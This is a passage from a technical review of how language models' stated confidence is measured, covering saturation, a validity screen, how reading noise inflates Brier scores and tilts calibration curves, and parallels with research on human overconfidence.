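After training, a finer scale can do at least as well as one with 21 values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B to give calibrated confidence in several formats. On mathematics, steps of 0.05, which give 21 values like the 0–20 scale, led to an ECE of 0.121 and an AUROC of 0.861. Steps of 0.01 led to an ECE of 0.086 and an AUROC of 0.863. Three verbal levels did worst on both measures. The advantage of 21 values may therefore be specific to models without such training.

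### Saturation and a screen for it

Discretisation becomes *saturation* when the few values a model uses are all near the top of the scale. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions at temperature 0. On average, 91.7% of readable replies gave a confidence of 95 or more (72.4% to 96.8% across models). The models answered only 59% to 76% of the questions correctly, and AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

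Cacioli checked each model with a validity screen adapted from clinical personality tests, where psychologists look for people who answer "true" to everything before they interpret the scores. The screen counts confidence of 0.50 or more as high. Suppose a model gives 350 right and 150 wrong answers, with confidence as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 330 | 135 |
| Low confidence | 20 | 15 |

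1. **Look for a nearly constant signal.** If there are fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of readings are on one side of 0.50, the verdict is "invalid" and the screen stops. Here, 465 of 500 readings are high, or 93%, so it continues.
2. **Check the counts.** If any of the four cells holds fewer than five answers, the verdict is "insufficient". The smallest cell here holds 15.
3. **Note the larger side.** A share of 95% or more brings a warning but no verdict.
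4. **Find the share of right answers with low confidence.** If it is at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 40%, the signal is invalid. Here it is 20 / 350, or 6%.
5. **Find the share of wrong answers with high confidence.** If it is at least 95%, and the lower end of its interval is above 90%, the signal is invalid. Here it is 135 / 150, or 90%.
6. **Check the direction.** Subtract the share of wrong answers with low confidence from the share of right answers with low confidence. A result above 0.05, with an interval that excludes zero, means that confidence points the wrong way, and the signal is invalid. Here the result is 0.057 − 0.100 = −0.043.
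7. **Report the correlation between confidence and correctness.** This doesn't affect the verdict.

The example passes as valid, although low confidence flags only 15 of the 150 errors. All seven models in the study failed step 1 with the 0–100 scale, and two of them never gave a confidence below 50. A well-calibrated model that is right 97% of the time would also fail step 1, because it would rarely give a confidence below 0.50, but these models were wrong far too often for that to explain their failures.

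In November 2026, a corrected version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) changed several of these rules. It dropped the minimum cell count, because a model that is confident about everything leaves the low-confidence cells empty, which is what the screen should detect. It also began requiring evidence that low confidence is more common among errors for a "valid" verdict. The previous version had passed some random signals in about half of simulated trials. In the example above, the 95% interval for the difference in step 6 runs from about −0.10 to 0.01, so the new verdict would be "indeterminate". The correction also withdrew the evidence, cited in the saturation study, that the screen predicts performance, partly because that evidence came from the same responses as the verdicts.

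Verdicts also depend heavily on the cut between high and low confidence. With a cut at 50, 24 of the 33 models in the atlas data got an invalid verdict. With a cut at 90 or 95, where models divide their answers, 28 or 29 got a valid one. An invalid verdict at 50 means 50 is a useless threshold for withholding answers, but the confidence scores may still rank those answers well. AUROC, which measures that ranking, ranged from 0.498 to 0.806 in the atlas.

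Larger models can saturate too. In Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of one set of questions. Training can reduce saturation. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that 97.7% of Gemma 3 4B's replies were at the ceiling before training on how often its sampled answers agreed, and 49.8% afterwards. Training on the same targets in shuffled order left AUROC at chance.

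### Why a saturated scale can look stable

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 1.0 to 96 of 100 answers and 0.6 to the other four. On a rerun, it gives 0.6 to four different answers. The scores match on 92 answers, and the average change is only 0.032. But the correlation between the runs is −0.04, because the first run doesn't help predict which answers will get the lower score in the second. If the low scores are also unrelated to correctness, AUROC will be about 0.5. High exact agreement and small average changes can therefore result from the narrow range of the scores alone.

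The screen's verdicts were stable for a similar reason. When Cacioli split the questions at random, the two halves gave the same verdict in all 14 combinations of model and format. If 98% of a model's readings are above 0.50, almost any random half will also exceed the 95% limit in step 1 and fail. This agreement shows that the models reliably saturate on this kind of question. Each answer had only one reading per format, so the data can't show whether confidence in a given answer is repeatable.

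Verdicts are much less stable when the signal varies. The corrected screen classified 20 models using their decisions to keep or withdraw answers to 452 questions each. Random halves of the data reproduced the full verdict at least 90% of the time for only six models.

### When the format damages the answer

The saturation study also tested ten verbal categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain", but that prompt disrupted the models' answers. Accuracy among readable replies fell below 5% in five of the seven models. Llama 3.1 8B was 65% accurate by the same measure, but only 31% of its replies were readable. The prompt told models to classify their confidence in "the answer above", without reasoning or explanation, before they had given any answer. Many models may have given the classification without answering the question.

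Kumaran used almost the same ten categories with larger models but asked for them in a separate call after saving the answer, and the labels worked. Even on questions where Gemma 4 31B nearly always gave 100 as a number, its labels differed between answers it later committed to and answers it withheld. The failure in the smaller models is therefore weak evidence against verbal scales.

Unreadable replies can also distort results without affecting the answers. In the atlas data, GPT-oss-120B gave no readable confidence on 980 of 1,500 questions, and the software recorded each as 50. The first version of the atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 and treated the model as a distinctive case of poor self-monitoring. Without the inserted values, its AUROC was 0.800, though the remaining 518 replies aren't a random sample of the questions.

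## What unstable readings add to the Brier score

An evaluator can calculate exactly how much unstable readings add to the Brier score. In the earlier example, the correct answer had confidence readings of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.85. Their squared errors average 0.038, but their mean, 0.833, has a squared error of 0.028. The difference of about 0.01 is the variance of the three readings around their mean.

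The same relation holds for any saved answer. Its correctness $y$ doesn't change between readings, and each reading is the mean reading $m$ plus an error $e$, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}(c-y)^2 = (m-y)^2 + 2(m-y)\,\mathbb{E}(e) + \mathbb{E}(e^2) = (m-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the answer's within-item variance. The middle term disappears because the errors average zero by definition. Averaging over $N$ answers gives

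$$\mathbb{E}[\text{BS}_{\text{single}}] = \text{BS}_{\text{mean}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2$$

The expected Brier score of single readings is therefore the Brier score of the mean readings plus the average within-item variance. This holds for any distribution of errors, and a given variance adds the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. Good calibration doesn't prevent this increase. In the four-way comparison, the noisy but calibrated model had a Brier score of 0.20, of which 0.0075 came from within-item variance.

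*AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses Jensen's inequality to make a weaker version of this argument. It is a technical report on a system that forecasts events by running a language model several times per question. In its example, one forecaster always gives 50%, and another gives 0% or 100% at random. The first has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, while the second averages 0.5. Jensen's inequality shows only that averaging helps, but the identity also gives the size of the gain. The random forecasts have a variance of 0.25, which equals the difference between the two scores.

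If the errors are independent, the average of $K$ readings has an error variance of $\sigma^2/K$, so averaging divides the amount the errors add to the score by $K$. In the main example, the within-item variance over wordings and runs was 0.010. If single readings in that example have a Brier score of 0.190, unlimited averaging would lower it to 0.180. Averaging one reading under each of four wordings would give an expected score of 0.1825. Averaging four runs of one randomly chosen wording would give 0.187, because all four share that wording's effect on the answer, which has a variance of 0.006.

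The remaining 0.180 still includes the uncertainty term, so it isn't a measure of miscalibration. How the 0.010 divides between the calibration term and resolution depends on how the readings of different answers overlap. Siegert describes corrections to those terms, but they address having too few answers, so they don't remove noise in the readings.

### Estimating the noise from two readings

Nobody can observe a mean reading directly, but two independent readings of each answer are enough to estimate both parts of the score. Multiplying the two errors against the truth gives

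$$\mathbb{E}[(c_1-y)(c_2-y)] = (m-y)^2$$

because independent measurement errors have an average product of zero. The average product over all answers therefore estimates the noise-free Brier score. Half the squared difference between the readings estimates the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(c_1-c_2)^2\right] = \sigma^2$$

Clinical researchers use an equivalent relation for repeated tests. *Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters* gives the standard deviation of the differences between two measurements as $\sqrt{2}$ times the within-subject standard deviation.

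Adding a second reading to the five items used to introduce the scores shows the arithmetic.

| Item | Correct | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Product of errors | Half squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| E | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Mean | | | | 0.132 | 0.016 |

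The two columns of readings have Brier scores of 0.152 and 0.144, which average 0.148. The two estimates, 0.132 and 0.016, also add up to 0.148, because their sum must equal the average Brier score in any data set. Averaging each item's two readings before scoring gives a Brier score of 0.140, which equals 0.132 plus half of 0.016.

That agreement follows from algebra alone, so it doesn't show that the estimates are right on average. To check that, suppose item B's reading is 0.9 or 0.7 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.8 and its variance is 0.01. Two readings then have four equally likely combinations. The products of their errors are 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, which average 0.04, the squared error of 0.8. The half squared differences are 0, 0.02, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.01, the variance.

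If C, D and E also alternate at random between their two listed values, while A always reads 0.9, the true noise-free score is 0.140 and the true noise is 0.008. The table overstates the noise because each of the four unstable items happened to give two different values. Five items are far too few for a useful estimate.

With more than two readings per answer, the evaluator can square the error of their average and subtract $s^2/K$, where $K$ is the number of readings and $s^2$ is their sample variance (with divisor $K-1$). For two readings, this gives the product of their errors. Weather forecasters make the same correction when they average a set of simulations. According to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), the uncorrected figure overstates the error of the mean in proportion to the spread, and most severely in small sets.

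### When the two-reading estimate fails

The estimates require the two readings to have independent errors and the same mean. If a service returns a stored copy as the second reading, the estimated noise is zero and the product equals the Brier score of the first reading. Using the same wording for both readings causes a milder version of this problem. In the main example, two runs of one wording would give a noise estimate of 0.004 and leave the other 0.006 of noise in the score that is meant to exclude it.

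A shift between the readings instead raises the noise estimate. If a model update raises every second reading by 0.1, half the mean squared difference goes up by 0.005. When the readings use different wordings, such a shift may be a real part of the noise, but a single pair of wordings gives a poor estimate of its usual size. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) gives a similar condition for a weather score that is corrected for the number of simulations. The correction is unbiased only if the simulations behave like independent draws from one distribution.

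The noise variance is usually easier to estimate than the Brier score. If reading errors are normally distributed with a variance of 0.010, reading each of 200 answers twice gives an estimate of that variance with a standard error of about 0.001. If the squared errors in the Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.2 across answers, the score for the same 200 answers has a standard error of 0.014. An evaluator can therefore estimate the noise variance from a repeated subset and subtract it from the single-reading score on all the answers. Real reading errors often include a few large jumps, which make the noise estimate less precise than it would be with normally distributed errors.

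### How much noise costs forecasting systems

Research on forecasting gives a rough idea of the loss in practice. A model's forecast doesn't affect the outcome, so the identity applies even if the model researches the question afresh on every run. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions. One run had a Brier score of 0.1517, while the average forecast from ten runs scored 0.1417.

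Averaging ten independent runs should remove nine-tenths of the within-question variance. That variance is therefore about 0.0100 / 0.9 = 0.011, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.105 per forecast. Unlimited averaging would give a score of about 0.141. Different search results probably cause some of this variation, so it can't be compared directly with the noise from asking again about a saved answer.

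*AIA Forecaster* shows how uncertain such a calculation can be. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen forecast for each question had a Brier score of 0.1182, against 0.1140 for the average of ten, which implies a variance of 0.0047. Another table gives 0.1199 for unaggregated forecasts on the same benchmark, which would imply 0.0066. The gap may come from a different random choice of forecasts. Averaging the Brier scores of all ten runs would give a steadier estimate than choosing one run.

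On a larger benchmark of 1,610 questions, the Brier score fell sharply between one forecast and five, then modestly between five and fifteen. This is the expected pattern if noise falls as $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of forecasts. Going from one forecast to five would remove 80% of the original noise, and going from five to fifteen would remove only another 13%.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the version of this relation that machine-learning researchers use for groups of models. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals its members' average squared error minus a term for their diversity. This is exact for any set of forecasts, but if the members are different models, the diversity term includes stable disagreements between them as well as run-to-run noise.

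### When every run produces a new answer

The identity needs another term when each run generates a new answer, because correctness then varies along with confidence. Let $m$ be the mean confidence over new answers to a question, and $\mu$ the model's expected accuracy on it. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}(c-y)^2 = (m-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu) + \text{Var}(c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(c,y)$$

The first two terms are the expected score from giving every answer the mean confidence $m$. Variation in confidence adds its variance to the score, as before, but subtracts twice its covariance with correctness, which is positive when the model tends to be more confident in its right answers.

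The earlier model, which is right 70% of the time, assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its right answers and 0.3 to its wrong ones. Its confidence has a mean of 0.72, a variance of 0.0756 and a covariance with correctness of 0.126. Using the mean for every answer would give a Brier score of 0.2104. Adding the variance and subtracting twice the covariance gives 0.2104 + 0.0756 − 0.252 = 0.034, the model's actual Brier score.

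An evaluator who ignored the covariance would treat the whole variance of 0.0756 as noise and subtract it from the Brier score of 0.034. The result would be −0.042, which is impossible for a mean squared error. In real data, the Brier score may be larger than the variance, so the result would look plausible even though the evaluator had still counted useful differences between answers as noise.

Variation in confidence between answers to the same question lowers the Brier score whenever the covariance of confidence with correctness is more than half the variance of confidence. For two answers whose confidence differs by 0.1, this means the more confident answer's chance of being right must be higher by more than 0.05 on average. If the chance of being right differs by exactly as much as confidence does, the covariance equals the variance, and variation lowers the score by its full variance.

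The product estimator also estimates a different quantity when each run produces a new answer. If the runs are independent, the expected value of $(c_1-y_1)(c_2-y_2)$ is $(m-\mu)^2$. In this example, that is 0.0004, the value found earlier for capability calibration, not the noise-free score for confidence in individual answers.

Suppose readings of the same saved answer also vary, with a variance of 0.010. The variance across runs then rises to 0.0856 and the Brier score to 0.044. Reading each new answer twice separates the variance between readings from the variance between answers. Half the squared difference between two readings of one answer averages 0.010, which is the variance that repeated readings of that answer could remove. The other 0.0756 comes from differences between answers.

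### How much the covariance matters in practice

The covariance can be zero even when confidence is well calibrated. This was true of Xia and colleagues' simulated estimator, which gave every answer to a question the same confidence. If noise made such readings vary between runs, all of that variance would add to the Brier score.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) drew 30 responses per question and found that confidence was only moderately better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones within a question. The right answer had the higher confidence in 62.3% of pairs when confidence was the model's probability that its answer was true, and in 56.1% when the model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The printed formula counts ties as failures, which puts methods that often repeat a number at a disadvantage.

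The result also depends on the model. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on mathematics and science questions. One of its certainty measures was the gap in log probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response. This measure's AUROC within questions was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B. A measure based on entropy gave Qwen3-8B an AUROC of only 0.499. These certainty scores have no Brier score until someone converts them to probabilities, but they show that an evaluator can't assume or rule out a large positive covariance without checking.

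### Noise in the bias-information-noise model

Research on human forecasting defines noise more broadly. The BIN model in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasters' errors into bias (systematic over- or underestimation), missing information, and noise (variability unrelated to the outcome).

They illustrate it with a game in which a forecaster predicts the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who learns the first result predicts 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, so the forecasts vary because of real information. If the forecaster unknowingly receives the result of an unrelated toss instead, the forecasts vary in the same way, but all the variation is noise.

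A forecaster who saw the same unrelated result again could give the same forecast. The within-item variance would then be zero, even though BIN would classify all the variation across games as noise. A language model that always gives higher confidence to longer questions would be similar if length had nothing to do with correctness.

The mathematics makes the difference precise. BIN represents each event by a hidden normal variable with a variance of 1, and the event happens if that variable is above zero. The forecaster's interpretation of the evidence is another normal variable. Its covariance with the event's variable is the information, $\gamma$, and the rest of its variance is the noise, $\delta$. Bias is the difference between the two variables' means. The forecast is

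$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the interpretation and $\Phi$ converts a z-score to a probability.

Two forecasters' interpretations of the same event have a covariance, $\rho$, which can reflect shared information or shared noise. If we replace the forecasters with reruns of a model, the variance between reruns on this scale is $\gamma + \delta - \rho$. With $\gamma = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.9$ and $\rho = 1.1$, this variance is only 0.1, because most of the noise recurs on every run. Some of the variance between reruns can also be information, if different runs draw on different relevant facts.

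BIN noise also overlaps with miscalibration. In BIN, "bias" means only that forecasts are too high or too low overall, and over- and underconfidence count as noise. A language model that is equally overconfident on every run can therefore have high BIN noise. BIN also works with z-scores rather than probabilities, so a move from 0.95 to 0.99 is a larger change than a move from 0.5 to 0.6. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have infinite z-scores, so Satopää and colleagues replaced them with 0.0001 and 0.9999. That choice could strongly affect the estimated noise for a language model that often states 100% confidence.

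Satopää and colleagues applied BIN to forecasting tournaments that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They compared untrained individuals with "superforecasters", the top 2% from earlier rounds. Lower noise accounted for a 23.5% reduction in the expected Brier score, lower bias for 15.0% and more information for 8.1%. The forecasters were different people, so this noise includes lasting differences between them.

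### What BIN found in language model forecasts

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), including two of BIN's creators, applied BIN to GPT-OSS-120B. They trained five versions of the language model on resolved news questions, rewarding each with a different proper scoring rule, then collected five forecasts for each of 965 new questions. The first three columns below show how much each BIN component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's expected Brier score. A negative figure means the component got worse.

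| Training reward | Bias | Information | Noise | Average Brier score of single runs | Brier score of median of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.1861 | 0.1788 |
| Logarithmic | 6.06% | 1.29% | 2.60% | 0.1653 | 0.1627 |
| Brier | 5.75% | 3.70% | 0.44% | 0.1648 | 0.1610 |
| Spherical | 6.35% | 2.16% | −0.38% | 0.1680 | 0.1648 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63% | 1.90% | 0.36% | 0.1677 | 0.1645 |
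| Beta(8,8) | 3.73% | 3.68% | −1.57% | 0.1731 | 0.1701 |

The logarithmic and Brier rewards led to almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic reward reduced noise more, while the Brier reward increased information more. This difference also appeared when the researchers trained each of these two versions three times. The other versions had only one training run each, and two of their noise estimates changed sign when the researchers used one forecast per question or the median of five.

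The last two columns give a rough check on rerun noise. If a median behaved like a mean, moving from one forecast to five would remove four-fifths of the within-item variance. On that assumption, the within-item variance would be about 0.009 for the untrained model and between 0.003 and 0.005 for the trained ones. By this measure, all five kinds of training made forecasts more repeatable, yet the BIN noise estimates were higher for the spherical and Beta(8,8) versions than for the untrained model. Either overconfidence or errors that recur across runs could explain the mismatch.

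Turtel and colleagues suggest that a forecaster with low bias and high noise may be attractive when users can combine repeated forecasts. This is true only for noise that changes between runs. The Beta(8,8) version had the highest BIN noise estimate of the six, but taking the median of five forecasts lowered its Brier score by only 0.0030, compared with 0.0073 for the untrained model.

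## What unstable readings do to calibration curves and ECE

Unstable readings always raise the expected Brier score, but they can raise ECE, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect on ECE comes from regression to the mean. Suppose a model's mean readings are calibrated and average 0.7, and one answer gets a reading of 0.9. High readings are disproportionately ones that noise has pushed up, so the answer's mean reading is probably below 0.9, and fewer than 90% of the answers with a reading of 0.9 will be correct. A plot of accuracy against one run of readings will therefore show overconfidence at the top of the scale and underconfidence at the bottom, even though the mean readings are calibrated.

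### How noise tilts the calibration curve

A linear model with normal errors gives the size of the effect. Let the mean readings $m$ follow a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. Each reading is $c = m + e$, where the error $e$ is normal, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is unrelated to $m$. When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line. The slope of that line is their covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. Here the covariance of $m$ and $c$ is $\tau^2$, because the error adds nothing to it, and the variance of $c$ is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. Therefore

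$$\mathbb{E}(m \mid c) = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(c-\mu) = \mu + \rho\,(c-\mu)$$

where $\rho$ is the reliability coefficient of one reading. If mean readings are calibrated, a share $m$ of the answers with mean reading $m$ is correct. If right and wrong answers with the same mean reading are also equally noisy, the accuracy at reading $c$ is simply the expected value of $m$:

$$P(y=1 \mid c) = \mu + \rho\,(c-\mu)$$

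The slope of the calibration curve equals the reliability coefficient, so the curve is the usual diagonal when readings are perfectly repeatable and a flat line at the overall accuracy when they are pure noise.

In the main example, one reading has a reliability of 0.75, and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the readings average 0.7, answers with a reading of 0.9 are right 85% of the time, and those with a reading of 0.5 are right 55% of the time. Kale's correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings suggest that noise tilts the calibration curve less than this. If they represent reliability, noise would make an answer with a reading 0.2 above the average look overconfident by only 0.02 to 0.03.

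The normal distribution would put about 7% of the example's readings above 1, so the model is an approximation. But if mean readings are calibrated, a least-squares line fitted to correctness against single readings has a slope of $\rho$ whatever the distributions are. The calibration curve itself may bend, for instance if wrong answers have noisier readings than right ones, because the most extreme readings will then come disproportionately from wrong answers.

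Noise tilts the calibration curve but can't raise average confidence above accuracy, because the errors average zero. Noise therefore can't be the main cause of severe overconfidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence of several models was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Gemma 3 4B was right on 15.7% of questions and had an ECE of 0.783. If its mean readings had been calibrated, its average confidence would have been close to 15.7%, however noisy the individual readings were.

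### How the noise divides between calibration and resolution

At reading $c$, the gap between confidence and accuracy is $(1-\rho)(c-\mu)$. With narrow bins and many answers, ECE is the average size of that gap:

$$\text{ECE} = (1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\lvert c-\mu\rvert$$

A normal variable lies about 0.8 standard deviations from its mean on average, which is 0.16 in the example. ECE is therefore 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, and all of it comes from noise.

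The calibration term is the average squared gap, which is $(1-\rho)^2$ times the variance of the readings, or 0.0625 × 0.04 = 0.0025. Resolution is the variance of the accuracies along the curve. It is 0.030 for mean readings. For single readings it is $\rho^2$ times their variance, or 0.5625 × 0.04 = 0.0225, which is 0.0075 lower. The calibration term and the loss of resolution add up to 0.010, the amount that noise adds to the Brier score.

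In general, when mean readings are calibrated, a share $1-\rho$ of the noise variance goes into the calibration term and a share $\rho$ into lost resolution. If readings are fairly reliable, most of the damage is therefore in resolution, which ECE doesn't measure. At a reliability of 0.9, noise that adds 0.010 to the Brier score would add only 0.001 to the calibration term. (Signals can also differ in resolution for other reasons while their ECEs look alike, as in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*.)

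### When single readings are better calibrated than their averages

Mean readings may themselves be miscalibrated. Suppose accuracy rises by $\beta$ for each unit of mean reading, while average confidence still equals overall accuracy. A slope $\beta$ below 1 means that mean readings are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious. The same derivation then gives

$$P(y=1 \mid c) = \mu + \beta\rho\,(c-\mu)$$

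We can estimate only the product $\beta\rho$ from a single run. A slope of 0.75 could come from calibrated mean readings with a reliability of 0.75, or from perfectly repeatable readings that are too extreme.

The table keeps the main example's noise and changes only $\beta$. In every row, noise adds 0.010 to the Brier score.

| Slope for mean readings | Slope for single readings | ECE of mean readings | ECE of single readings |
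|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.046 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the slope of 4/3 and the reliability of 0.75 cancel out exactly. Answers with a reading of 0.9 on a single run are right 90% of the time, but answers with a mean reading of 0.9 are right about 97% of the time, so complete averaging would raise ECE from 0 to 0.046. Averaging would also lower the Brier score by 0.010, because resolution would rise by 0.0133, from 0.0400 to 0.0533, and the calibration term by only 0.0033. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would conclude that averaging had made the confidence worse.

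The noisy but calibrated model in the four-way comparison is a more extreme case. Its mean readings differed by only 0.10 between easy and hard questions, while its accuracies differed by 0.40, a slope of 4. Its single readings were calibrated because this slope multiplied by its reliability of 0.25 is 1.

### A check on simulated confidence

The simulation by Xia and colleagues provides a test with readings that are far from normally distributed. One estimator reports each question's true chance of success. Another outputs only 1 or 0, with the probability of a 1 equal to that chance, so its mean reading for each question is perfectly calibrated.

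The chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance is 1/12. The readings are 1 half the time, so their total variance is 1/4. Reliability is therefore 1/3, and the slope result predicts an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 2/3 when the reading is 1 and 1/3 when it is 0. The gap between reading and accuracy is 1/3 in both cases, so ECE should be 0.33, as it was in the simulation.

The within-item variance averages 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6. The Brier score of the mean readings is also 1/6, so noise should double it to 1/3. The simulated scores were 0.17 and 0.33. By the split derived above, two-thirds of the added 1/6 goes into the calibration term and one-third into lost resolution. Only the shortcut for normal readings fails here. Its ECE of 0.27 is too low because it underestimates the average distance of these readings from 0.5.

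Xia and colleagues describe the 0-or-1 estimator as the worst calibrated of the four they simulated. This is true of its individual readings, but its mean readings match accuracy exactly.

### Error models of human overconfidence

Psychologists confronted this problem in the 1990s, after two lines of research on human judgment had reached opposite conclusions. Studies of how people revise their opinions compared average judgments with known objective probabilities and generally found people too cautious. Calibration studies grouped judgments by stated probability, checked how many were correct, and generally found people overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the direction of the analysis. They also reproduced both results with a model in which each response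 is a true judgment disturbed by random error.

The third row of the table shows how this can happen. With a slope of 1.15, the answers' true chances of being right and their readings both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Answers with a reading of 0.9 are right 87% of the time, which looks like overconfidence, but answers with a true chance of 0.9 have an average reading of 0.87, which looks like underconfidence. Both analyses are correct, but describing the model's typical confidence also requires an estimate of the noise.

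Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explained overconfidence as regression were using "overconfidence" to mean something other than what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction matters for language models too. If a product shows single confidence readings, answers marked 0.9 will be wrong more often than that score suggests, so its users face real miscalibration. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the model's usual confidence in those answers is 0.9.

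Random error also doesn't account for all human overconfidence. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for separating systematic bias from random error, which compares people's overconfidence with what a perfectly calibrated judge with random error would show. In their new study, people were clearly more overconfident than that benchmark.

Unlike test theory, these error models add the error to a hidden true judgment, which may not equal the mean reading. Suppose the true judgment is 1.0 and the error is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The scale stops at 1, so the readings are 1.0 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.95. Test theory counts the missing 0.05 as part of the mean reading, not as error, and no number of repeats will reveal it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this a scale-end effect.

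The response format changes the effect of such errors. Juslin, Olsson and Björkman (1997), in *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment*, showed that response error should produce more overconfidence on a scale from 0 to 1 than on one from 0.5 to 1, and illustrated the difference with data. This can happen, for example, when someone whose true confidence in a statement is 0.5 reports 0.4 or 0.6. If a researcher converts each report to confidence in the favoured side, both become 0.6, although that side is right only half the time. On the shorter scale, the minimum is 0.5, so the reports are 0.5 and 0.6, and average confidence is only 0.55.

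### The hard-easy effect

Error models were also one explanation for the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin and colleagues argued that the effect was largely an artefact. Besides scale-end effects, they identified a problem they called linear dependency. Suppose a person's accuracy and average confidence are both 0.75 on every topic, but by chance they get 80% of one test right and 70% of another. Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives −0.05 for the first test and +0.05 for the second. The second test looks harder and seems to cause overconfidence because the same chance error affects both the accuracy score and the overconfidence calculated from it.

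They corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. For scale-end effects, they fitted an error model to the calibration curve and the distribution of responses. The fitted error variance was 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14. For linear dependency, they measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other.

| Data | Change in overconfidence per unit of accuracy |
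|---|---|
| Original | −0.63 ± 0.31 |
| Corrected for scale-end effects | −0.41 ± 0.31 |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 ± 0.27 |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 ± 0.27 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, so the remaining effect could be zero. Juslin and colleagues warned that each correction adds assumptions, and that errors in those assumptions may accumulate.

The way researchers chose questions also affected overconfidence. Across 130 data sets on two-choice general knowledge questions, mean confidence was 0.73 both when researchers sampled the questions at random from a defined domain and when they picked them in other ways. Accuracy was 0.72 for the random samples and 0.64 for the others, so overconfidence was 0.01 and 0.09 respectively. Response noise alone can't produce this difference. Tricky questions can lower accuracy without changing confidence.

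Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows that the effect doesn't even require noisy readings. If $d$ is the proportion correct on a test and $f$ is average confidence, then

$$\text{cov}(d,\, f-d) = \text{cov}(d,f) - \text{var}(d)$$

A negative result is a hard-easy effect, which occurs whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. In Merkle's model, a judge with confidence spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 shows the effect for any error variance below 0.167, including zero. Published estimates of the error variance are far smaller, between 0.015 and 0.03.

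Merkle considers even those estimates surprisingly large for random error and argues that they probably include systematic biases. The estimates come from fitting a model to calibration data, so anything that flattens the curve can be counted as random error. For language models, repeated readings of the same answers can measure the noise directly, which avoids this problem. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* also estimated the error in human judgments from several measures of the same uncertainty, and found more random error on a 0–100 probability scale than on two seven-point rating scales.

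Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, criticised error models for making few predictions about changes in procedure. They gave 184 students 30 questions about personal finance. Overconfidence fell when students judged the probability of each option separately instead of judging their chosen answer against the alternative. A supporter of an error model could say that separate judgments reduced random error, but only after seeing the result. Asking the same students twice could have tested that explanation directly.

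In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a hard-easy effect in 11 language models. They consider regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the effect in humans, and expected a similar effect in models if their confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. In one of their tests, LifeEval, the model predicts a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age. It then states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables supply the actual probability.

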